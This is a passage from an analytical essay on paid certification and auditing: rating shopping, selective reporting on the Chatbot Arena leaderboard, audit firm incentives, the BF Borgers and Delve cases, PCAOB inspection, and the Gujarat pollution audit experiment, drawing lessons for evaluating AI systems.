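Other theories are more favourable to competition and to payment by sellers. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) finds that a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, while competing certifiers can end up revealing everything.

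Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and the only certifier approves all but the very worst. Buyers assume anything without a certificate is nearly worthless, and they pay about 50 for a certified product. Almost every seller will therefore pay up to about 50 for a certificate that gives buyers almost no information. A rival could offer to certify exact quality, which would attract a seller whose product is worth 80.

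Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose, but Bolton and colleagues point out that rating agencies do not. In addition, competition leads certifiers to reveal more only if buyers understand what a vague certificate leaves out. Wary buyers understand this, but a naive buyer pays 50 for the vague certificate and has no reason to prefer the exact one.

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, defend certification that sellers buy. A seller uses a certificate to show that its product is good, while a buyer uses one to inspect a product it doubts. If good sellers always get certified, buyers can infer that an uncertified seller's product is not good. A certifier that buyers pay, by contrast, earns more when buyers remain in doubt and want inspections.

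This argument also holds only if buyers are wary. The naive investors in Bolton and colleagues' model learn nothing from a missing rating, so an issuer can hide bad news by publishing no rating. A seller's certificate is useful only if the certifier would have refused one to a worse product. Having the developer pay for testing could work well for the hospital choosing an AI agent if the hospital knows that careful developers always publish the results of a particular test and that the tester can't sell a pass.

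When investors pay for ratings, they have no motive to shop for them, because they gain nothing by misleading themselves. Skreta and Veldkamp consider one exception, funds that are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds. Such a fund might want an inflated rating so that it can buy a bond, but it would still bid according to what it knows, which limits the effect on prices.

The greater difficulty is keeping the agencies in business. An agency can copy a finished rating at almost no cost, so the price each investor must pay to cover the cost of producing it depends on how many buy. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and each of 50 investors would pay up to $5,000. If all 50 buy, each pays $2,000, but a lone buyer would have to pay the full $100,000 and would decline. The market can therefore settle with everyone buying or with no ratings at all. Even a working market loses customers,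 because securities prices reveal some of what informed investors know, and other investors can see those prices for free.

Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that biased ratings may be better than none, though they think large institutions could sustain an investor-paid market because each has enough at stake. AI buyers include both large and small organizations. A national hospital chain might pay for a full evaluation by itself, but 50 small clinics would need a way to commit to sharing the cost. Bolton and colleagues suggest taxing bond transactions to create a common fund for ratings, but the government would then have to choose the agencies and monitor their work.

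### What happened to bond ratings

One study of competition among rating agencies supports the pessimists. Bolton and colleagues report that Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative as Fitch gained market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). But Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings would have become more favourable anyway, so this finding isn't enough to tell whether its growth lowered standards.

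Fitch, like its two larger rivals, earned its fees from issuers. A new agency paid by investors might have a different effect, because it would have less reason to inflate issuers' ratings, and its own ratings could embarrass rivals that did.

The evidence of ratings shopping in mortgage securities is mixed. After 2005, the share of subprime deals rated by only two of the three big agencies rose substantially, and investors could see the change. When an ordinary corporate bond had two ratings, they always came from S&P and Moody's, but a subprime deal's two ratings could come from any two of the three. This is consistent with shopping, although Bolton and colleagues don't regard it as proof. They also cite research by Adam Ashcraft and colleagues, who found that signs of incentive problems were correlated with differences in ratings but saw no general decline in standards before the crisis.

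Joseph Mason and Josh Rosner, whom Skreta and Veldkamp cite, found that complex debt obligations defaulted much more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings. Honest mistakes could produce the same pattern, since many of these products depended on the same housing market. The agencies also worked with poor information. When one of them reviewed 45 loan files, it reported signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one.

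Only indirect evidence suggests that sophisticated investors discounted ratings that others believed. None of it compares what informed and uninformed investors paid for the same securities. Studies reviewed by Bolton and colleagues find that bond and stock prices fall after a downgrade but barely move after an upgrade. Investors may have distrusted good news that the issuer had paid for, or companies may have announced their own good news before the agency did. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned investors in 2005 not to rely on ratings alone for complex debt, but his warning isn't evidence of who followed it.

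### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. The ranking became a standard guide for the press, the industry and researchers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions of a model under code names and published a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Another 16 Meta versions appeared on Arena's ranking for images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on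 the same leaderboard, and they say their own experience on it prompted the research.

Choosing among versions can raise a score because one version may get lucky with its voters, which is the shopping bias derived above, or because it may be better at pleasing them. To isolate luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

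The 17-point gap between the copies is unsurprising, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 11 points. On average, two identical copies would then differ by about 12 points, and the higher score would overstate quality by about 6. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the highest score would overstate it by about 22 points on average.

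Arena replied that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the experiment gives no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from random error. Arena's stronger argument is that the effect is small. It calculated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

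Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, putting it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the arithmetic above, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and the second about 27. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had picked the spread themselves instead of taking it from Arena's data. The simulation therefore shows how selection works but is little evidence of how much Meta gained.

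The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues believe only certain developers knew they could run many private tests. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Equal access would make the ranking fairer between developers but would not make the published scores more accurate, since everyone could then publish a lucky result.

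New votes fully remove the luck from a version's score only if Arena excludes the old ones. Suppose luck raised a version's score by 20 points in 1,000 votes before release. If Arena adds 2,000 votes afterwards and weights all votes equally, about 7 of those points remain, compared with none on average if it counts only the new votes.

But new votes don't remove the effect of choosing a version for its appeal to voters. Arena regards this as a benefit because the test helps developers find their best model. It does benefit people who share the voters' preferences, but a hospital might care more about accuracy than a friendly tone, and the version with the most votes may not be the most accurate of the 27.

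The published score may even belong to a different product. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena's operator criticised Meta for not making clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. The operator then added the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick to the ranking. A buyer who chose the downloadable version because of the first score would have relied on a different model's result.

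Private tests also give a developer data. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% with none to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. Collecting more votes would not remove gains of this kind. However, Arena pointed out that the benchmark has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

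### Publishing every score

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes to Arena. Two directly address shopping by having Arena permanently publish the score of every version a developer submits and set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. The other three would have Arena remove models even-handedly, show models to voters more fairly, and list the models it has removed.

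Arena has adopted some related changes but not the first two. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September, LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, published a policy that went further, marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The company also promised a public list of retired models. The policy still let developers test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw a version before its test was complete.

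Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (revised April 2026) addresses the mismatch between tested and released models. A developer that wants a score at the time of an early release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also states that it can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so a developer can't call off a test that is going badly. Developers can still test several unreleased versions and keep the rejected scores private.

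Bond rating agencies tried a different remedy in 2008, when New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three big agencies under which issuers would pay for the initial analysis before seeing a result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this makes agencies honest because they earn the same whatever they report. Issuers can still hide honest ratings, so Bolton and colleagues recommend also requiring that every rating be published.

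With both rules in force, an issuer in the model buys only one rating. In the numerical example, publishing two ratings would bring in 6.75 less than publishing one, before fees, because two agencies sometimes contradict each other. The agencies compete to be the one hired, and fees fall to zero. Selective publication no longer misleads investors, but they lose the second opinion. Paying in advance, like any flat fee, also gives an agency no reason to work hard, and issuers who expected careless work would stop hiring it.

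A duty to publish is also hard to enforce. Skreta and Veldkamp note that an agency can pass off a rating as informal advice, and that an issuer can alter a bond slightly so that an unwelcome rating no longer applies. An AI developer could similarly change a model's settings and call it a new version. It could also run a copy of the test in private and order the official one only when it expected to pass.

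Publishing the number of attempts would be easier than publishing every result, and it would let a careful reader look up the correction in the table above. But naive readers would ignore the number and still take the best score as the true one. To protect them, the evaluator would have to make the correction itself or base the published score only on votes or tests held after the developer made its choice.

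## Company audits: large networks, small firms and report mills

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts examined by an outside auditor. As with bond ratings, the company being checked pays, and investors rely on the result. But an issuer can sell a bond without a rating, whereas a listed company must buy an audit every year, even if its investors don't care who does it. A company with such investors has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest audit the law accepts.

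The audit market has long had tiers. A few international networks (the Big Eight in the 1980s, the Big Four today) audit most large companies, and many small firms compete for the rest. A company that was content with a local auditor would often move to a well-known national one when it first sold shares to the public. If audits differ, this move makes sense, because new investors will pay more for accounts they trust. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes an older view that the tiers mean little because every auditor follows the same standards. An American commission wrote in 1978 that audits differed little from the viewpoint of the buyer, meaning the company's management. People who held the older view attributed the move to a national auditor to prejudice among the banks that sold the shares.

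### Why a large auditor has more to lose

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave the best-known reason to expect better work from large auditors. She defined quality as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Her argument mainly concerns reporting. With invented figures, it goes as follows:

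1. An auditor has to learn how a new client works, so the first audit costs it 130 and later ones cost 100. Changing auditors also costs the company 10 in disruption.
2. The incumbent can therefore charge more than its costs. If it charges 110 and a rival offers a first audit for 100, the company gains nothing by leaving, because the disruption uses up the saving.
3. The rival offers 100 because it expects to keep the client for three more years and earn 10 in each. Ignoring interest, these profits repay the 30 it loses on the first audit, and competition keeps it from charging more.
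4. Once the auditor has the client, it has 30 in future profits to lose. The company can threaten to leave unless the auditor approves its accounts.
5. But an auditor that gives in may lose its other clients too if the truth comes out.

Suppose the chance of exposure is 10%, and exposure would drive every client away. An auditor with five clients, each worth 30 in future profits, gives in because it risks an expected loss of 15 to keep 30. An auditor with 200 such clients refuses because its expected loss would be 600. More generally, an auditor has reason to give in to any client whose share of its future profits exceeds the probability of exposure.

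Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning costs, and that DeAngelo had not explained clearly why an auditor with more to lose would be better at finding a breach. A local office of a large network may also depend heavily on one client. But the studies that Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite find that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the office. This may be because a failure at such a client would damage the office's reputation most.

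DeAngelo's third step predicts low fees in an auditor's first year, and for decades researchers seemed to find them. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, traced the finding to a gap in American disclosure rules. When a company changes auditors during the year, the old auditor has usually reviewed some of the quarterly accounts, but the company has to disclose only what it paid the new one. In 62% of 3,102 first-year audits, the company disclosed only that fee. After correcting for the missing part of the year, Barua and colleagues found higher than normal first-year fees and no link between discounts and poor audits.

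This removes the evidence for a discount, but new auditors may still make the loss that DeAngelo described. In the example, a new auditor that charged 115 would charge more than the incumbent's 110 and still lose 15 on its first audit. Researchers can't see such a loss in the fees because they don't know the auditor's costs. The client's leverage comes from the auditor's future profit, whether or not the auditor made an early loss to win it.

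### What the choice of auditor reveals

Investors can learn something about a company from its choice of auditor. In 1986, Sheridan Titman and Brett Trueman modelled an owner who is selling shares in a company and knows more about its value than investors do. In their model, an owner with good news gains more from a careful auditor than one with bad news does.

Suppose strong companies are worth 160 and weak ones 100. A careful auditor charges 20 more than a cheap one and exposes a weak company three times in four. Investors pay 160 for a company with a careful auditor and a clean report, and 100 for any other. The owner of a strong company does better with the careful auditor, getting 140 after the extra fee instead of 100. If the owner of a weak company hired the careful auditor, the company would sell for 160 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise. That averages 115, or 95 after the extra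 fee, so this owner does better with the cheap auditor and a price of 100.

Wary investors can therefore tell the companies apart by their auditors. If investors were naive and paid 130 for any company with a clean report, neither owner would have reason to spend the extra 20. The law requires both owners to buy an audit, but they choose different tiers only because investors look at the auditor's name.

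In this example, all the careful auditor's clients are strong companies, so they would have reliable accounts even if the auditor did nothing. Anyone who simply compared the two tiers would mistake the clients' quality for the auditor's.

### How much better large auditors are

Early researchers struggled with this problem. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose compared the clients of large and small auditors in a sample of 276 companies and found that they differed consistently only in size. Research on fees, which Simunic and Stein review, was also inconclusive. In 397 American audits, the Big Eight charged about the same as smaller firms or slightly less. They charged more in a sample of 136 Australian companies, but later work suggested that this premium was largely confined to the smallest clients.

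Later researchers matched each client of a large auditor with a similar client of a small one. In 2011, Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang found that the Big Four's advantage disappeared in matched samples. Mark DeFond, David Erkens and Jieying Zhang replied that this result depended on the matching method. They tried many reasonable methods, and most showed an advantage for the large firms on most measures of quality. Some difference probably remains, but it is smaller than comparisons of unmatched clients suggest.

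An auditor's general price level may indicate the quality of its work better than its tier does. Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, separated the premium that an auditor charges all its clients from any extra that a particular client pays. Auditors with higher general premiums did better work, even after allowing for Big Four membership. The client-specific extra wasn't linked to quality, so a company that pays more than its auditor usually charges isn't necessarily getting a better audit.

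These results concern companies with outside investors. *Auditor Size, Partner-Specialization, and Private Company Audit Adjustments*, a study of privately owned American securities firms, notes that auditors of private companies have relatively little incentive to compete on quality, because managers may choose the auditor themselves.

### Changing auditors to get a better report

A company can't hide an audit report it dislikes the way an issuer can hide an unwelcome rating, but it can look for a more lenient auditor the following year. Early studies suggested that this rarely worked, because companies that changed auditors after a bad report usually got another bad report.

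That comparison can mislead if the companies that switch auditors are in worse shape than those that stay. Suppose 100 troubled companies switch after a warning and 80 of them receive a second one, while another 100 stay and only 70 do. Switching appears to have backfired, but if 95 of the companies that switched would have received a second warning from their old auditors, switching spared 15 of them.

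In a study of British companies published in 2000, Clive Lennox estimated the report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. He estimated that companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, which implies that they successfully shopped for favourable ones, some by switching auditors and others by keeping the one they had. The estimate depends on how well his statistical model captures the differences between companies that switch and those that don't.

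Investors don't clearly punish companies for moving to a smaller auditor. Simunic and Stein describe a study of 51 companies on the two main New York exchanges that switched between Big Eight and smaller auditors from 1973 to 1979. Share prices tended to fall after moves to smaller auditors and rise after moves to the Big Eight, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

### BF Borgers

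In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the Colorado audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. According to the SEC (2024), 369 clients had included the firm's work in their public filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75% of those filings, more than 1,500 in all, relied on audits or reviews that broke professional standards.

Borgers had staff copy the working papers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and pass them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer, although the firm had not obtained the second reviews that American rules require before an auditor can issue a report. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and both accepted a permanent ban from auditing companies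 that report to the SEC.

DeAngelo's argument that larger auditors have more to lose applies to an auditor that does a favour for one client and puts its business with the others at risk. An auditor that skimps on every client saves more as it grows, so its gain increases along with its potential loss, and even having 369 clients may not deter it. If skimping saves 40 on each audit and exposure would cost 30 in future profits per client, skimping is profitable at any size. The same is true of a firm that monitors AI systems for hundreds of hospitals and skimps on all of them.

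The penalty changes this only a little. The $14 million in fines comes to about $38,000 per client. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $3,800 per client for two and a half years of neglected audits.

The companies hired BF Borgers, and their investors relied on it. The SEC also charged the firm with lying to its clients about whether its work would meet the standards, so some of them may have been naive rather than looking for a lenient auditor. The trade publication The Progressive Accountant noted that the SEC's action named no clients, although press coverage had concentrated on one, Trump Media.

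The Progressive Accountant put the total at 2,175 filings over the 30 months, more than three every working day. Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024). American companies' annual reports name their auditors, and the rules require public disclosure of the partner in charge of each audit, so an investor could have noticed the unlikely workload without seeing any working papers. The SEC credited its own staff with the investigation and did not say what had prompted it.

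Better-informed investors may already have discounted the shares of the firm's clients, but the case offers no direct evidence that they did. Even a large fall in share prices after the charges wouldn't show that investors had been fooled, because each company now had to find a new auditor. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) also predicted lawsuits against the companies, including claims that would not require proof of intent. Prices before the charges would be a better test. If investors had paid less for a dollar of reported profit at these companies than at similar clients of other small auditors, some of them had probably noticed a problem with BF Borgers in particular.

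Such a discount would also have helped uninformed investors. When informed investors trade enough to set the price, everyone who buys the shares pays the lower price. In the bond model, by contrast, naive investors bought at prices that informed ones refused. But the discount would not have improved the audits, and it would have hurt any honest company that had hired the firm in good faith.

### Inspecting the auditors

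American accounting firms used to review each other's work. After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. Its inspectors re-examine selected audits, so inspection is a form of back-check. Some proposals for AI auditors would begin with a register like the PCAOB's.

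Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, compare inspection with peer review. In their model, a company wants to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The auditor's effort is the probability that it catches a bad project. If it misses one, it issues a clean report, and a stakeholder who represents investors can then check that report at a cost. A check that reveals a bad project costs the auditor a penalty. The auditor's best choice is

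effort = ½ × (L/k) × a,

where L is the penalty, k measures how costly effort is, and a is the probability that the stakeholder's checking reveals a bad project the auditor has missed. The ½ is the chance that the project is bad.

Under pure peer review, the stakeholder has expert knowledge that may reveal whether the project is bad, but decides how much to check only after seeing the auditor's report. Under pure inspection, the stakeholder has no such knowledge but commits in advance to how much to check.

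| Stakeholder | Auditor catches a bad project | Check reveals one the auditor missed | Bad project escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, decides afterwards | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Uninformed, commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Fully informed, decides afterwards | 32% | 80% | 14% |

*Calculated from the model, with L/k and the stakeholder's own incentive to check both set at 0.8.*

An uninformed stakeholder who decides afterwards how much to check will check little, because most clean reports are correct. The auditor expects this and makes less effort. Committing in advance to a level of checking helps, but full knowledge helps much more, because the stakeholder then checks hard exactly when something is wrong. Gao and colleagues prove that the auditor's effort always rises as the stakeholder becomes better informed. With the figures in the table, a peer reviewer who learns the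 truth 27% of the time, and otherwise learns nothing, lets through about as many bad projects as an inspector.

A company's investors all rely on the same audit, so one informed stakeholder protects the others, as with uniform service in the worked model. But an auditor can still tailor its effort to each company.

Gao and colleagues assume that peer reviewers act in investors' interests, but acknowledge that auditors who review each other may return favours, which would weaken the case for peer review. They also show that inspection becomes more attractive relative to peer review when checking is expensive, as it often is for complicated companies.

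Research suggests that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux, whose work Gao and colleagues cite, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that did not let American inspectors in. Auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

The benefits are uneven, however. Gao and colleagues cite one study that found inspections improved audit quality mainly among the Big Four, and others that found inspections burdened small firms more and encouraged some to leave the market. These effects could widen the gap between large and small firms, but the firms that leave may be the worst ones. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that the small auditors who left after the 2002 law had done poorer work than those who took over their clients.

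Inspection results also inform some buyers. Erinc, in a thesis chapter written with Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies prefer auditors with better inspection records. In 2025, the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditor. The chairs said inspection reports were important when they judged an auditor, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. But 82% of them served companies that used a global network, so the interviews are weak evidence about companies that hire small firms.

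### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB's approach is changing. In January 2026, the SEC (2026) appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman and three other new members to the five-member board, and promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". Enforcement actions had already declined in 2025, according to Mondaq. By August, the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

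Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's quality control system, such as its training, supervision and internal reviews. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* argues that faults in individual audits often come from weaknesses in the system, so correcting the system can prevent them. This is plausible for a large network with thousands of audits. But BF Borgers fabricated its records of review, and a firm willing to do that could also describe a quality control system it doesn't use. Inspectors would still need to compare the description with actual audits.

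The board has also relaxed its quality-control standard, QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. The original version required firms that audit more than 100 companies to have an outsider assess their quality control, which would have covered a firm like BF Borgers, with 369 clients. The new board voted unanimously to remove this requirement, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism*, and argued that the changes would reduce the burden on firms without harming investors. George Botic, the only current member who had approved the original standard, objected to the removal, Accounting Today reported. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

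Later that month, the PCAOB adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board will direct enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That would concentrate effort on the worst cases, but a careless audit of accounts that happen to be correct causes no such damage, so a firm could skimp on its audits for years before doing anything the board would prioritise.

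### Security reports and the allegations against Delve

Accountants also write SOC 2 reports, in which they give an opinion on how a software company protects its customers' data. The law generally doesn't require a report, but many business customers won't buy software without one. The software company pays for the report, and its customers rely on it.

Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for these examinations. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked for a former Delve client accused Delve of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper examination, and telling clients they had met requirements that Delve had skipped (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). AIChief's *Delve Under Fire for Fake Compliance* reports that the post describes a December email alleging that Delve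 had leaked a spreadsheet containing confidential client reports.

Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims. According to Development Corporate, Delve denied generating the reports. It attributed their similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients announced they were moving to rivals. In April, the start-up programme Y Combinator asked Delve to leave, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post from another compliance company. Neither the clients' decisions nor Y Combinator's proves that the allegations are true.

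Allegedly, 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical passages, including the same grammatical errors. The shared errors show that the reports had a common source, but that source could have been a template. Stronger evidence would be identical test results for companies with different systems, or a report that described a security measure the client had never introduced.

A client can recognise that last kind of falsehood because it knows its own security measures, but its customers usually can't. The client may have little reason to complain, since it needs the report to win their business. If the allegations are correct, staying silent may still harm the client. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certifications.

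## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so it is hard to know how much better audits would be under another arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For half the plants in a two-year trial, researchers picked the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had engineers recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their plants polluted less.

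### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the trial had to hire a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant was both the buyer and the overseen party, and the board was a relying party. People who lived near the plant were also principals but had no say in who did the audit.

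The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that chose their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have charged so little without skipping some measurements.

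The board suspected as much. One official recalled a "gut feeling" about some auditors, "but we had no proof", according to a teaching case from the HKS Case Program (2016). In 2005, a group of plant owners sued to end the audits, arguing that the board had never used the reports. They lost in 2010, but the board did give most reports only a formal review because it didn't trust the reports. It avoided being misled but learned little, like a wary hospital that pays only for cheap monitoring.

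### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 240 kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
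3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

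The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

### How the researchers identified false reports

A single suspicious reading proves little, because emissions vary from day to day. Near the end of the second year, the colleges therefore back-checked a sample of plants in both groups. Auditors working under the old system had not been warned that this could happen. Daily variation should average out over hundreds of readings, so a large gap in one direction between the audits and the back-checks needs another explanation.

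The pattern was clearest for suspended particulates, the soot and dust in boiler exhaust. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-check readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
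| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

*Approximate shares for all pollutants, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.*

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points (95% interval about 16 to 31), or about 80%. These are shares of pollutant readings, not of plants, and plants averaged about seven readings each. Some misreporting remained. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

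Plants may have caused part of the gap by running their pollution controls on the day of the audit, since auditors arranged their visits in advance and the back-checks came unannounced. This doesn't explain why the gap was smaller under the new system, because plants in both groups could do it and those with a stricter auditor had more reason to. Nor does it explain why the colleges found more very low particulate readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

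Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, compared with 15 points across all auditors. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting better auditors. The same firm reported more honestly when the plant hadn't chosen it and someone might check its work, much as the vendors in the worked model took more care with clients who looked closely.

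### Less pollution, mainly from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Neither the fall in water pollution nor the much smaller fall in air pollution was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level.

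A few very high readings at plants under the old system also affect the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties help explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. A truthful audit therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave plants slightly over the limit a much weaker one, since they could expect little more than a letter.

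### What each part may have contributed

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because the same plants also got the fixed fee and the back-checks. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. The parts also seem to depend on one another. Random assignment stops a plant from replacing a strict auditor, but the assigned auditor can still invent readings or take a bribe. Back-checks make that riskier, but if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. A higher fee pays for the measurements, but without back-checks an auditor could keep the money and skip the measurements.

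The accuracy bonus is easier to examine because it began a year later. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system gradually fell, probably because plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.44), while reports under the old system hardly changed. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, the researchers also showed auditors how the bonus formula would have scored their first-year readings, and the number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. Either change could explain part of the jump.

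The bonus alone would probably not have kept auditors honest. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than one with no measurements, but the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid. An auditor who cared only about the current fee would have gained by inventing the readings, so auditors probably also feared losing future work or their certification. Reports under the new system were already less favorable in the first year, when the researchers had announced no penalty for inaccuracy.

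There is tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy even without the other reforms. When the colleges began checking plants still under the old system, auditors with a recently checked client became more accurate with their other clients in that group, apparently because they realised those plants might be checked too.

The new audits cost almost twice what plants had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution control, and its benefits at about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive. The cost of pollution control, for example, includes equipment but not operating costs.

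### Clean plants and honest auditors

Some auditors were honest even under the old system. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 firms that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. The least accurate firm was off by about 1.5 standard deviations.

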